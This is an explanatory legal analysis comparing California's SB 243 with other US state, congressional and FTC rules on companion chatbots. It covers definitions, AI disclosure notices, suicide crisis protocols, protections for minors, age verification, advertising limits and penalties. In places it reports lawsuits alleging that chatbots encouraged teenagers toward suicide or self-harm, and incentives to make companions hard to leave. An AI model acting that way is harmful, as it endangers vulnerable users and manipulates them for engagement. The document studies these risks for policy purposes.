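# California's SB 243 compared with other companion chatbot rules in the states, Congress and the FTC

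## The five measures and the chatbots they cover

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) is a 2025 state law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. People talk to them as a friend, a partner or a confidant. Four other American measures from the same year deal with overlapping products. New York has a law on "AI companions" and Utah has one on mental health chatbots. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban AI companions for minors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to hand over information about their chatbots. Only the three state laws regulate how companies run these products.

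In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's provisions for minors with stricter ones, so any statement about SB 243 needs to specify the date it applies to.

Lawmakers acted after reports of children's deaths. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* on a Colorado girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The news site PYMNTS describes a 14-year-old who took his own life after developing a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a role-play service. Families have sued several AI companies, and parents have testified before state legislatures and the Senate. The lawsuits allege that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, which is harder to prove than heavy use before a death.

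Research on the benefits and harms of companion chatbots is limited. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, and a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts.

### The order of events

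- 30 January 2025: Senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243 in California.
- 13 March 2025: Assembly Member Clyde Vanel introduces a bill to add an Article 47, on AI companions, to New York's General Business Law.
- March 2025: Utah's governor signs HB 452, the mental health chatbot law.
- May 2025: Utah's law takes effect on the 7th. New York enacts Article 47 that month as part of its state budget.
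- 11 September 2025: The FTC issues its orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, a power to compel information for the study of an industry. A 6(b) order is not in itself an accusation.
- 13 October 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 243.
- 28 October 2025: Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act.
- 5 November 2025: New York's law takes effect.
- 1 January 2026: SB 243 takes effect.
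- 30 April 2026: The Senate Judiciary Committee approves an amended GUARD Act.

Supporters of more than one of these laws have called theirs the first in the nation, but each claim is true only in a narrow sense. Utah acted before New York and California, but its law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy. New York enacted rules for companion chatbots in general five months before California did. California's was the first companion chatbot law with protections specific to minors, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

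Utah and New York could not have copied the enacted SB 243, which did not exist until October 2025. Their legislators could have read the bill, which Padilla introduced six weeks before Vanel's proposal, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), appeared. But a bill can change a good deal before it becomes law, and New York's statute was already on the books when California's legislators finished theirs. If there was any borrowing between those two enacted texts, California borrowed from New York.

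The GUARD Act has not become law. The committee approved it 22-0, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, and the committee's chairman reported the amended text to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. By then Hawley had nineteen cosponsors from both parties. PYMNTS later described the bill as awaiting a vote in the full Senate, with a companion measure in the House. No floor vote had been reported by early December 2026, and the bill lapses in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends. It also competes with other child-safety legislation. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes four other proposals that a Senate committee advanced in August 2026, and a House-passed package that several senators dismissed as "toothless".

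### What counts as a companion

A company whose product falls outside a law's definition has no duties under it. McQue found technology companies trying to get state chatbot rules written to exempt some of their key products.

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, not by what the company meant to build or how it advertises the product. The text Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers an AI system that people can address in ordinary language, that adapts its replies and sounds human, and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". After the word "including", the definition mentions human-like traits and the ability to keep up a relationship from one conversation to the next. The Future of Privacy Forum lists these as conditions, but "including" more often introduces examples. If they are examples, a chatbot that forgets everything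 between sessions could still count.

Three exclusions narrow this:

- Business bots, if their only use is customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance.
- Video game bots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on anything else outside the game.
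- Stand-alone voice assistants, meaning speakers that take voice commands, so long as they neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.

A smart speaker running a recent language model might well fail to meet that last condition. The same assistant in a phone app would not qualify for the exclusion, because an app is not a stand-alone device.

New York starts from design. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user, whether romantic, platonic or otherwise, by doing the following:

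1. retaining information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and keep it going;
2. asking unprompted "emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user;
3. sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

New York's statute joins its three criteria with "and", so a system must meet all of them to be covered. The Future of Privacy Forum calls California's definition "slightly broader" because it mentions neither memory nor unsolicited prompts. That seems an understatement, because a company could keep its chatbot's memory and long personal conversations, train it never to bring up feelings first, and have a reasonable argument that New York's law no longer applies. The same change would not take the chatbot outside California's definition.

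The business exclusions also differ. New York exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. California exempts a bot with those kinds of purposes only if it has no other use. A general assistant sold as a work tool that many customers also use for companionship has a fair claim to New York's exemption but a weak one to California's. New York also exempts customer service systems and tools for a business's internal use, but it has no exclusion for games.

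The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) covers only mental health chatbots, a narrower category than companion chatbots. To qualify, a chatbot must use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. Its supplier must also represent, or a reasonable person must believe, that it can provide therapy or help a user manage or treat a mental health condition. Because a reasonable person's belief is enough, disclaiming therapy in the terms of service may not exempt a company. The definition does not depend on a chatbot's memory, affection or personality. The law excludes tools that only deliver scripted material, such as guided meditations, and tools that only match people with human therapists.

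The committee-reported version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) applies its disclosure rules to every "artificial intelligence chatbot", but its ban for minors covers only chatbots that are "AI companions". It defines a chatbot as a service that accepts open-ended input and generates adaptive responses that are not fully predetermined. The definition excludes services that give only "contextualized replies", a phrase the bill does not define, and cannot respond on a range of topics outside a narrow purpose. An AI companion is a chatbot that also simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction. It can do this by showing persistent affection or attachment towards the user, by engaging in interactions involving the user's emotional disclosures, or by presenting a persistent persona and holding itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social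 entity.

The committee heavily rewrote the definition of a companion. As introduced, the bill described companions as giving "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs", the same wording as SB 243, which Newsom had signed fifteen days earlier. It also covered systems designed to facilitate "therapeutic communication". The definition in the reported text contains neither phrase.

The FTC sent orders to seven named companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, without defining a legal category of chatbot. A competitor with an identical product did not have to respond, and other companies cannot tell from the orders whether their own chatbots are companions.

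The measures also differ in whom they bind and which users they protect. SB 243 binds the operator, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, with no minimum size. New York also uses the term "operator", Utah uses "supplier", and the GUARD Act uses "covered entity". All three state laws protect adults as well as children. SB 243 as signed added duties towards a known minor, a user whom the operator knows to be under 18, so an operator that did not know a user's age did not owe that user those duties. The GUARD Act would close that gap by requiring age verification, the stricter kind of age assurance (any method of establishing how old a user is), before anyone could use a companion.

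### Five products under the definitions

Suppose five companies offer a general assistant that remembers its users, a role-play character that acts as a devoted friend, an app that treats anxiety through generated conversation, a shop's customer service bot, and a game character with generated dialogue. The table shows how each measure most likely applies to these products, based on its text and, for SB 243, the version that was signed.

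| Product | SB 243 | New York | Utah | GUARD Act companion | GUARD Act chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | Probably | Uncertain | Usually not | Uncertain | Yes |
| Role-play character | Yes | Probably | Not unless it poses as a therapist | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy app | Probably | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Shop's service bot | No | No | No | No | Not if confined to shop business |
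| Game character | Not if confined to the game | Usually not | No | Uncertain | Not if confined to the game |

The table has no column for the FTC because the agency's orders apply to the companies that received them, whatever their products. OpenAI, which makes a general assistant, and Character Technologies, which makes role-play characters, both received orders. A start-up that received no order would not be covered, even if it offered the same two products.

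General-purpose assistants are the hardest case, and the most important because so many people use them. Under California's law, such an assistant looks capable of meeting social needs because it adapts, it remembers and people confide in it. Its maker could reply that answering questions pleasantly is not a relationship, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty for general-purpose tools. In New York, the result may depend on small conversational habits. For example, if a user mentions a bad day and the assistant asks how long things have been difficult at home, the statute doesn't settle whether that is a direct response or an emotion-based question that goes beyond one.

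Utah's law would not normally cover general assistants. But its test depends partly on what a reasonable person believes, and that could change if enough people use these assistants for help with anxiety or depression.

Under the GUARD Act, the assistant is plainly a chatbot. Whether it is also a companion depends partly on whether its users make emotional disclosures, as a student does by telling a homework helper about a breakup. The exchange must also simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction, and a sympathetic reply might or might not be enough. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the revised bill's "vague standards" and expects some smaller developers to block younger users or disable conversational features rather than risk the penalties. That prediction seems realistic for a product whose status is this unclear.

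There is little doubt about the role-play character, which is close to the product California's legislators had in mind. A persistent persona presented as a fictional character also fits the GUARD Act's wording almost exactly. Coverage in New York is less certain, because a character that only reacts, and never asks about the user's feelings unprompted, lacks one of the behaviors in the state's definition. Utah's law becomes relevant if the character presents itself as a psychologist. A supplier would argue that everyone knows it is fiction, and a court would have to decide what a reasonable user believes.

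The therapy app is the main target of Utah's law, provided that its replies are generated and not scripted. It fits the other definitions less clearly. California's definition refers to social needs, and treating anxiety is arguably a medical one, though an app that remembers its users and comforts them probably meets both kinds. New York's three behaviors closely resemble a therapist's technique, but the app's maker could deny having designed it to simulate a relationship. The app also invites emotional disclosures, which suggests that it is a companion under the GUARD Act. But a companion must first be a chatbot, so an app that can only give contextualized replies about anxiety might fall outside the Act's definitions of both.

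The shop's bot is outside every companion definition as long as it handles only orders and returns. Its status is less clear if the retailer gives it a name and a personality and has it remember and chat with customers. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty "may easily stray" into offering a companion chatbot. The warning concerns a 2026 Washington State law, but that law shares much of SB 243's vocabulary, and in California the retailer could no longer claim that customer service was the bot's only use. If the shop uses a general-purpose model and lets it answer questions about anything, the bot probably also meets the GUARD Act's definition of a chatbot.

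SB 243 has a specific exclusion for game characters, but a developer loses it once the character can talk about the player's mental health or anything else outside the game. The character is then a companion only if it meets the general definition. New York's Article 47 has no game exclusion, so a character that remembers the player, asks how they are feeling and keeps up a conversation about their life could be an AI companion. New York's legislators seem to have noticed this problem, because a later statute on online platforms, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), reuses the Article 47 definition but excludes game characters whose interactions stay strictly within the fiction. That exclusion takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to the later statute. The GUARD Act has no game exclusion either, and its persona test explicitly includes fictional characters. A developer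 would therefore have to show that the character simulates no relationship or emotional interaction with the player, or that it can talk only about the game.

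## What each measure requires a chatbot company to do

Once a chatbot meets one of these definitions, its company may have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, respond when they mention suicide or self-harm, protect minors, or restrict advertising and the sale of what users disclose. None of the five measures imposes all of these duties. SB 243, as in force in 2026, has no rules on advertising or data, and Utah's law has no rules for minors. The FTC's orders impose none of the duties.

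### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

SB 243 requires an operator to notify users that its chatbot is not human only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was. The operator of an app that is labeled as an AI on every screen can therefore argue that it owes adults no notice. Operators must always notify users they know are minors. They must also remind those minors at least every three hours in a continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

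New York's notice goes to every user and only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human. Section 1702 of the General Business Law, *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires the notice at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. An earlier State Senate bill prescribed the exact words, including a sentence that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), describes that sentence as part of the law, but the enacted text does not contain it.

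Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before a user can access its features, again when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. Someone who opens a therapy app every day may therefore see the notice only once.

The GUARD Act would require every chatbot to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI, and would bar it from claiming to be human or presenting itself as a licensed professional. The chatbot would also have to tell users, at the start and "at reasonably regular intervals", that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a professional for such advice.

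The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both Hawley's original bill and the committee's replacement. The original required a chatbot to remind users every 30 minutes that it is an AI and not a person. The committee's version requires that notice only once in a conversation, but still requires the chatbot to repeat the notice about professional services, which tells users that it is not a therapist.

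### Do reminders help?

In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York State Assembly member Alex Bores argued for reminders. He said that people may know a companion is an AI but start to treat it like a human anyway, and that an interruption can stop an emotional attachment from developing.

Some research fits this account. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists studies in which people who attributed human qualities to a chatbot tended to use it more or to show signs of addiction. In another study it lists, people who kept less psychological distance from a chatbot were more likely to depend on it emotionally. A reminder might help if it creates distance. But these are associations, and depending on a chatbot may instead lead people to see it as more human.

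Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, made the case against mandatory reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they doubt that reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to, and they warn that reminders could worsen the distress of users who are already isolated. Their paper did not include an experiment, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

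Their worry about isolated users has some indirect support. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between using an AI companion and greater well-being was strongest among the loneliest. A notice that spoils the experience may therefore hurt those users most. But the same paper also cites research linking heavier chatbot use to more loneliness and dependence over time, so they may also benefit most from an interruption.

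A good test would randomly assign companion users to see reminders or not, and no one appears to have published one. The closest trials tested other things:

- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games for three weeks. It examined whether the chatbot helped or harmed their relationships with other people, and whether seeing it as human-like affected the result.
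- A trial with 981 participants, which *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes, compared different versions of ChatGPT over 28 days.

Neither trial shows what a notice every three hours would do.

The break reminder has a separate rationale, because it could shorten a session even if the user already knows the chatbot isn't human. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports a survey of 404 people in which problematic use statistically accounted for a link between longer sessions and loneliness. Participants answered at a single point in time, so the survey can't show whether long sessions make people lonely or lonely people stay longer. In a survey of 123 Replika users, those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. These users came from social media groups about companion chatbots, which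 probably attract the most attached users.

SB 243 puts the break reminder and the statement that the bot is not human into one notice. Researchers would find it hard to tell which part had an effect, even in a careful study of California's young users. The three-hour interval is another weakness. SB 243 does not define a "continuing" interaction, so an operator could treat each visit as a new one, and a teenager who talks to a companion for 40 minutes five times a day might never see the notice.

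### Responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm

An operator in California may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a crisis protocol intended to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the operator must show a notification that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

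New York requires a companion to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address a user's expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). When it detects them, it must refer the user to the national 988 crisis line or a similar service. The operator does not have to publish anything. The earlier bill also covered users who talked about physically or financially harming other people, but the final law does not.

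California's protocol is supposed to prevent a role-play character from describing death as a beautiful escape, even to a user who has never mentioned suicide. New York's protocol would not catch this, because it looks for alarming statements by the user. However, New York explicitly requires detection, which California only implies by requiring a referral.

Neither law requires a person to read the conversation, tell a parent or check on the user later. The chatbot can show the crisis line's number and carry on talking. California requires companies to maintain a protocol, so a single missed message would not clearly break the law if the protocol was otherwise sound.

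Utah's law covers chatbots that people use for mental health problems, but it doesn't require a crisis protocol. Instead, a supplier can write and file a safety policy to qualify for an affirmative defense, which frees a defendant from liability if the defendant proves certain facts. The policy must describe how the supplier responds "in real time to acute risk of physical harm", how licensed therapists take part in development, and how the supplier tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. These requirements are far more detailed than anything in SB 243, but they apply only to suppliers that want the defense.

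The GUARD Act would not require companies to refer users in crisis to a hotline either. It would criminalize offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it pushes minors towards suicide, which might deter the worst products.

### Protecting minors

SB 243 limits sexual content only for users the operator knows are minors. For these users, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct and from "directly stating" that the minor should engage in such conduct. Written sexual role-play seems to fall outside both limits if it includes no images and does not tell the minor to do anything. Operators must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

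New York's Article 47 has no separate rules for minors, but a second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law prohibits a dozen features when a companion talks to someone under 18. For example, the companion may not suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child, use flattery, or encourage secrecy. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that companies will have to offer several methods of age assurance, including one that does not rely on government identification, and then delete the age data.

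The GUARD Act would bar minors from using companion chatbots. Every user would need an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until each user proved they were an adult, and then recheck users periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. A company could rely on an identity document, or on age information that a bank, app store or operating system had already derived from one. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether a user is an adult, which might include estimating age from a face.

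### The dispute over age checks and bans

In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, published by his office, Senator Blumenthal argued that social media had shown that technology companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. SB 243 lends some support to that argument, because its duties towards known minors give operators an incentive not to find out how old their users are. Mandatory age checks would remove that incentive.

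They would also burden every adult who uses a companion. EFF objects that the bill would make companies collect sensitive identity data, discourage people from speaking freely and take the decision away from parents. EFF's *Tell Congress Oppose the GUARD Act* adds that it would shut out adults who cannot prove their age. The concern about speech seems especially strong for companions, because a man who wants to talk about his sexuality or his drinking may well decide not to if he has to upload his driving licence first.

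The committee's changes weaken some of these objections. The original bill required age checks for every chatbot, while the reported version requires them only for companions. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that users would have to prove their age every time they talked to a companion, but the bill's text only requires companies to re-verify accounts "periodically". Companies would have to collect as little data as possible and could not sell or share it. They could keep it for as long as compliance reasonably required, but a company facing repeated checks might take that to mean a long time.

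Access is harder to resolve because the definition of a companion is uncertain. Critics told The Record that the bill could prevent children from using chatbots for homework help. A homework helper is not obviously a companion, but a developer that fears the penalties might block minors anyway, as EFF has warned. Large companies have less reason to block them because they can afford lawyers and separate products for teenagers. Blumenthal warned colleagues that lobbyists would invoke the First Amendment and urged them to stand firm, but that does not answer the objection.

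*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes both bans for minors and age checks for all users. It proposes a "child flag" that parents could set once on a device and that apps with age-restricted content would have to check. Combined with a law like SB 243, the flag would make it hard for an operator to claim it didn't know a user was a child, and adults would not have to identify themselves. But the flag is voluntary, so it would miss children whose parents never set it, probably including some who most need protection.

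Each of these approaches will misclassify some users. Rules that rely on the company's knowledge of a user's age or on a voluntary flag will leave some children using the adult version, while rules that require proof of age will shut some adults out. How much these errors matter depends on how dangerous companion chatbots are for the average teenager, which existing research can't yet establish.

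New York's second law restricts what companion chatbots can do with minors rather than imposing a complete ban. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) argued on behalf of a technology industry association that the law's definitions were vague and that it should protect children under 13, not everyone under 18. That cutoff would have excluded the 14-year-old and the 16-year-old whose deaths The Record describes in its account of the GUARD Act.

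### Advertising and the sale of disclosures

Only Utah's law restricts how a company can make commercial use of what users tell a chatbot. The company may not sell or share what a Utah user types into a mental health chatbot, or health information that identifies the user. It may advertise a product in the conversation only if the chatbot labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. It also may not use what the user types to choose which products to advertise or how to present them, so it cannot show someone a mattress advertisement because they mentioned insomnia. The chatbot may still recommend a licensed therapist, even a specific one.

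The law's exceptions to the sharing ban cover only health information. For example, a supplier may share health information with a contractor that helps run the chatbot, under federal health privacy standards. Read literally, the law would let the supplier send that contractor a user's account of her panic attacks but not her remarks about the weather, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

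SB 243 and New York's Article 47 contain no comparable rules, and the GUARD Act protects only the data that companies collect to verify age. SB 243 leaves other laws in force, so a California operator still has to follow the state's general privacy law. But SB 243 itself doesn't stop an operator from using a lonely person's conversations to sell them things. Ambrose supports disclosing paid content but opposes bans on targeted advertising, so would accept only part of Utah's approach. Utah's stricter rule seems justified for a chatbot that people use like a therapist, because a label does little to protect someone whose symptoms determined which advertisement appeared.

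### A four-hour conversation

The table shows the notices each law would require if a 15-year-old talked to a role-play companion chatbot for four hours and mentioned self-harm in the second hour. Utah's law would not normally cover this product, so its row assumes the teenager is using a therapy app instead.

| Law | At the start | When she mentions self-harm | After three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
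| SB 243, operator knows her age | AI notice | Crisis referral | Break reminder and AI notice |
| SB 243, operator does not know her age | AI notice only if the bot would mislead a reasonable person | Crisis referral | Nothing |
| New York, Article 47 | Notice, unless she has already had one that day | Crisis referral, if the protocol detects the remark | Notice that she is not communicating with a human |
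| Utah, therapy app | AI notice on first use or after seven days away | No mandatory referral | Nothing, unless she asks |
| GUARD Act | No access, if the age check works | Does not arise | Does not arise |

SB 243 requires crisis referrals for users of any age, but it requires break reminders and limits on sexual content only when the operator knows the user is a minor. The law does not define "knows". If a 15-year-old tells the companion her age, the operator's system holds that information, but perhaps no employee has seen it. A court would have to decide whether telling the chatbot is the same as telling the company.

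The GUARD Act would prevent a minor from discussing self-harm with a companion chatbot only if the age check worked. If she used her older brother's verified account, the companion would have to give her the AI notice and the notice about professional services, but the Act would not require it to do anything about the self-harm. She could also use a general assistant that does not count as a companion, which the Act would not require to check her age or refer her to a crisis line. In California or New York, she could still get a referral under state law if the assistant met the state's definition of a companion, because the Act preserves state laws that are at least as protective.

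## Who enforces the rules and what regulators learn

SB 243 gives no state agency the job of enforcing it. Under the version in force in 2026, someone who has suffered an injury has to sue the operator. Only the government can bring a case under New York's and Utah's laws. The GUARD Act would also rely on government lawyers, mostly federal ones.

### Private lawsuits in California

The California Legislature gave the right to sue to any person who suffers "injury in fact" as a result of a violation. A plaintiff would have to prove the following:

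1. The defendant is an operator, and its product is a companion chatbot.
2. The operator broke one of SB 243's duties, for example by having no crisis protocol.
3. The plaintiff suffered an injury in fact. SB 243 does not define the phrase, but American courts generally use it for a real harm to the plaintiff personally, as opposed to an objection to how a company behaves.
4. The violation caused that injury.

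A plaintiff who wins can get an injunction ordering the operator to comply, reasonable legal fees, and damages equal to actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Causation will often be the hardest part to prove. An adult who always knew her companion was software would struggle to show a missing notice hurt her. A man who spent his savings on a companion because he thought a woman was writing to him would have a much better case. After a suicide, the family would have to show that a proper crisis protocol would probably have made a difference.

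The statute gives this right to any injured "person", so a parent might be able to sue over their own injury as well as their child's. The law firm Perkins Coie describes it more narrowly, as a right for users.

The $1,000 minimum helps plaintiffs whose distress is real but hard to measure in dollars. How much it helps depends on what counts as one violation, which SB 243 also leaves undefined. Suppose an operator knows a girl is 15 and fails to send her a break reminder in forty conversations, each longer than three hours. If a court treats that as a single violation, the minimum is $1,000. If it counts each missed reminder as a violation, the minimum is $40,000, and a company that made the same mistake with thousands of teenagers could owe a great deal.

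National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) contrasts SB 243, which lets injured people sue, with California's 2018 bot law, which required disclosure but had no private right of action. SB 243 contains no civil penalties, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal points out, so an operator owes nothing under this law for a violation that injures nobody. The state's attorney general could probably still use California's general law against unfair business practices.

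### Government enforcement in New York and Utah

New York's attorney general can take an operator to court even if no one has been harmed. Under the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025), the attorney general needs only satisfactory evidence that the operator has broken the law or is about to. The attorney general can ask for an injunction, civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day and any other remedy the court thinks appropriate. The penalties go into a state suicide prevention fund. Users have no right to sue under Article 47, as the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms, so an injured New Yorker would need another legal claim.

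In Utah, the Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation without going to court. If the division sues, the court can impose fines of the same size and issue an injunction. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), the court can also make the supplier give up money it received through the violation and pay it to injured customers. A supplier that loses must cover the division's legal and investigative costs, and it can owe up to $5,000 more for each later violation of an order.

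The affirmative defense in Utah's law covers only charges under the state's professional licensing law, not any of these fines. The licensing law matters here mainly because it bans practicing a licensed profession without a license, a serious worry for a company whose app talks to people like a therapist. But a supplier with an excellent safety policy can still be liable for $2,500 each time its chatbot fails to disclose that it is an AI.

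To use the defense, a supplier must write a safety policy, file it with the Division of Professional Licensing and show that it was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the AI models and training data behind the chatbot, its handling of user data, its compliance with federal health privacy rules, and its work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety. The policy has to state what the chatbot is for and what it can and cannot do, and to describe the supplier's procedures for:

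- involving licensed therapists in development and review, and following clinical best practices;
- testing, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human;
- identifying foreseeable harms, acting to prevent or reduce them, and letting users report harmful conversations;
- assessing and responding to risks to users or other people, in real time if someone is in acute physical danger;
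- reviewing safety, accuracy and effectiveness regularly and objectively;
- giving users instructions for safe use, and making sure they understand that the chatbot is an AI and what its purpose and limits are;
- putting users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement and profit;
- preventing discrimination against users;
- complying with federal health privacy standards and with consumer protection law, including Utah's own chatbot rules.

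Filing a policy costs $400. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) warns that a supplier whose policy falls short "might not qualify" for the defense. The statute does not require the division to approve a policy's contents, so a supplier may not find out whether its policy is good enough until someone brings a case against it. The requirement to compare the chatbot with human therapy looks especially hard to meet, because a convincing test would resemble a clinical trial.

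### Federal penalties under the GUARD Act

The committee's version of the GUARD Act would allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of its rules on accounts, age checks and disclosures, or of its ban on companions for minors. The Senate text requires no particular state of mind for these violations, so an honest mistake could still lead to a penalty. The U.S. Attorney General would bring the cases. State attorneys general could sue only for injunctions, and the bill gives users no right to sue.

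It would also create two federal crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offense and no prison term. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or show them certain sexual material. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to harm themselves, kill themselves or commit violence. A company commits either crime only if it makes the chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that the chatbot does these things. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk.

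This condition is easy to miss. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, describes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots do these things but does not mention what the company has to know. The amounts can also be confusing, because the official document prints the deleted original text, with maximums of $100,000, above the committee's replacement.

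The committee raised the fines but narrowed the crimes, which in the original version had included designing or developing a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors into sexual conduct. It also deleted a provision that would have let the Attorney General issue subpoenas to investigate violations. Without that power, government lawyers might find it harder to learn what a company's age checks do before filing a civil case.

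### A missing notice and 1,000 users

Suppose all three state laws cover a companion chatbot that offers something like therapy. Over ten days, it unlawfully fails to tell 1,000 new users that it is an AI. In the table, each user counts as one violation in California and Utah, while New York's penalty applies once per day, regardless of the number of users. Each state's figure is calculated as if all 1,000 users lived there.

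| Law | Calculation | Result | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | 1,000 users × $1,000 | At least $1 million, if every user sues and proves injury | The users |
| New York | 10 days × $15,000 | At most $150,000 | Suicide prevention fund |
| Utah | 1,000 users × $2,500 | At most $2.5 million | Consumer protection education fund |

California's minimum figure assumes that an unlikely number of users would sue and prove injury. If only 20 did, the minimum would fall to $20,000 plus their legal fees.

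New York's maximum penalty does not depend on the number of users. It is higher than Utah's if there are fewer than 60 users, and higher than California's minimum if there are fewer than 150. New York's law is therefore comparatively harsh on a tiny start-up and mild for a company with millions of users, unless the violation lasts a long time. The maximum for a full year is about $5.5 million.

These results depend on how a court counts violations. New York's statute allows the daily penalty "for a violation". If each user's missing notice were a separate violation lasting all ten days, the maximum would be $150 million. Under the GUARD Act, the maximum would be $250 million if each user counted as one violation.

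### What the FTC asked seven companies

A user can see that a notice is missing, but not whether a company tested its chatbot on distressed teenagers or trained it to keep them talking. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide that kind of information: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Instagram's owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They had 45 days from receiving the orders to respond, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

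The FTC wanted to know how the companies:

- make money from users' engagement;
- process what users type and generate replies;
- develop and approve characters;
- test and monitor for harm, before and after release;
- reduce harm, particularly to children;
- inform users and parents about the chatbots' features, intended audience and risks;
- enforce their own rules, including age limits;
- use or share personal information from conversations.

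The question about money is probably the most useful for lawmakers. If longer conversations earn a company more, it has a reason to make its companion hard to leave, and outsiders can't easily tell how strong that incentive is.

The commissioners approved the orders 3-0. A 6(b) study usually leads to a report, such as the FTC staff's report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud computing companies (FTC, 2025). The study can also lead to regulation or lawsuits, which is how the law firm DLA Piper (2025) interpreted the chatbot orders.

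The FTC had not yet published its report when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave an interview to the news service MLex in June 2026. *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports his view that lawmakers needed empirical evidence to sort through a debate that revolves around anecdotes and high-profile incidents. The findings would also guide the agency's enforcement, though he signaled a cautious start. No report had appeared by early December 2026, almost fifteen months after the orders. In that time, the Senate committee rewrote and approved the GUARD Act, and California replaced part of SB 243, without the evidence Ferguson said lawmakers needed.

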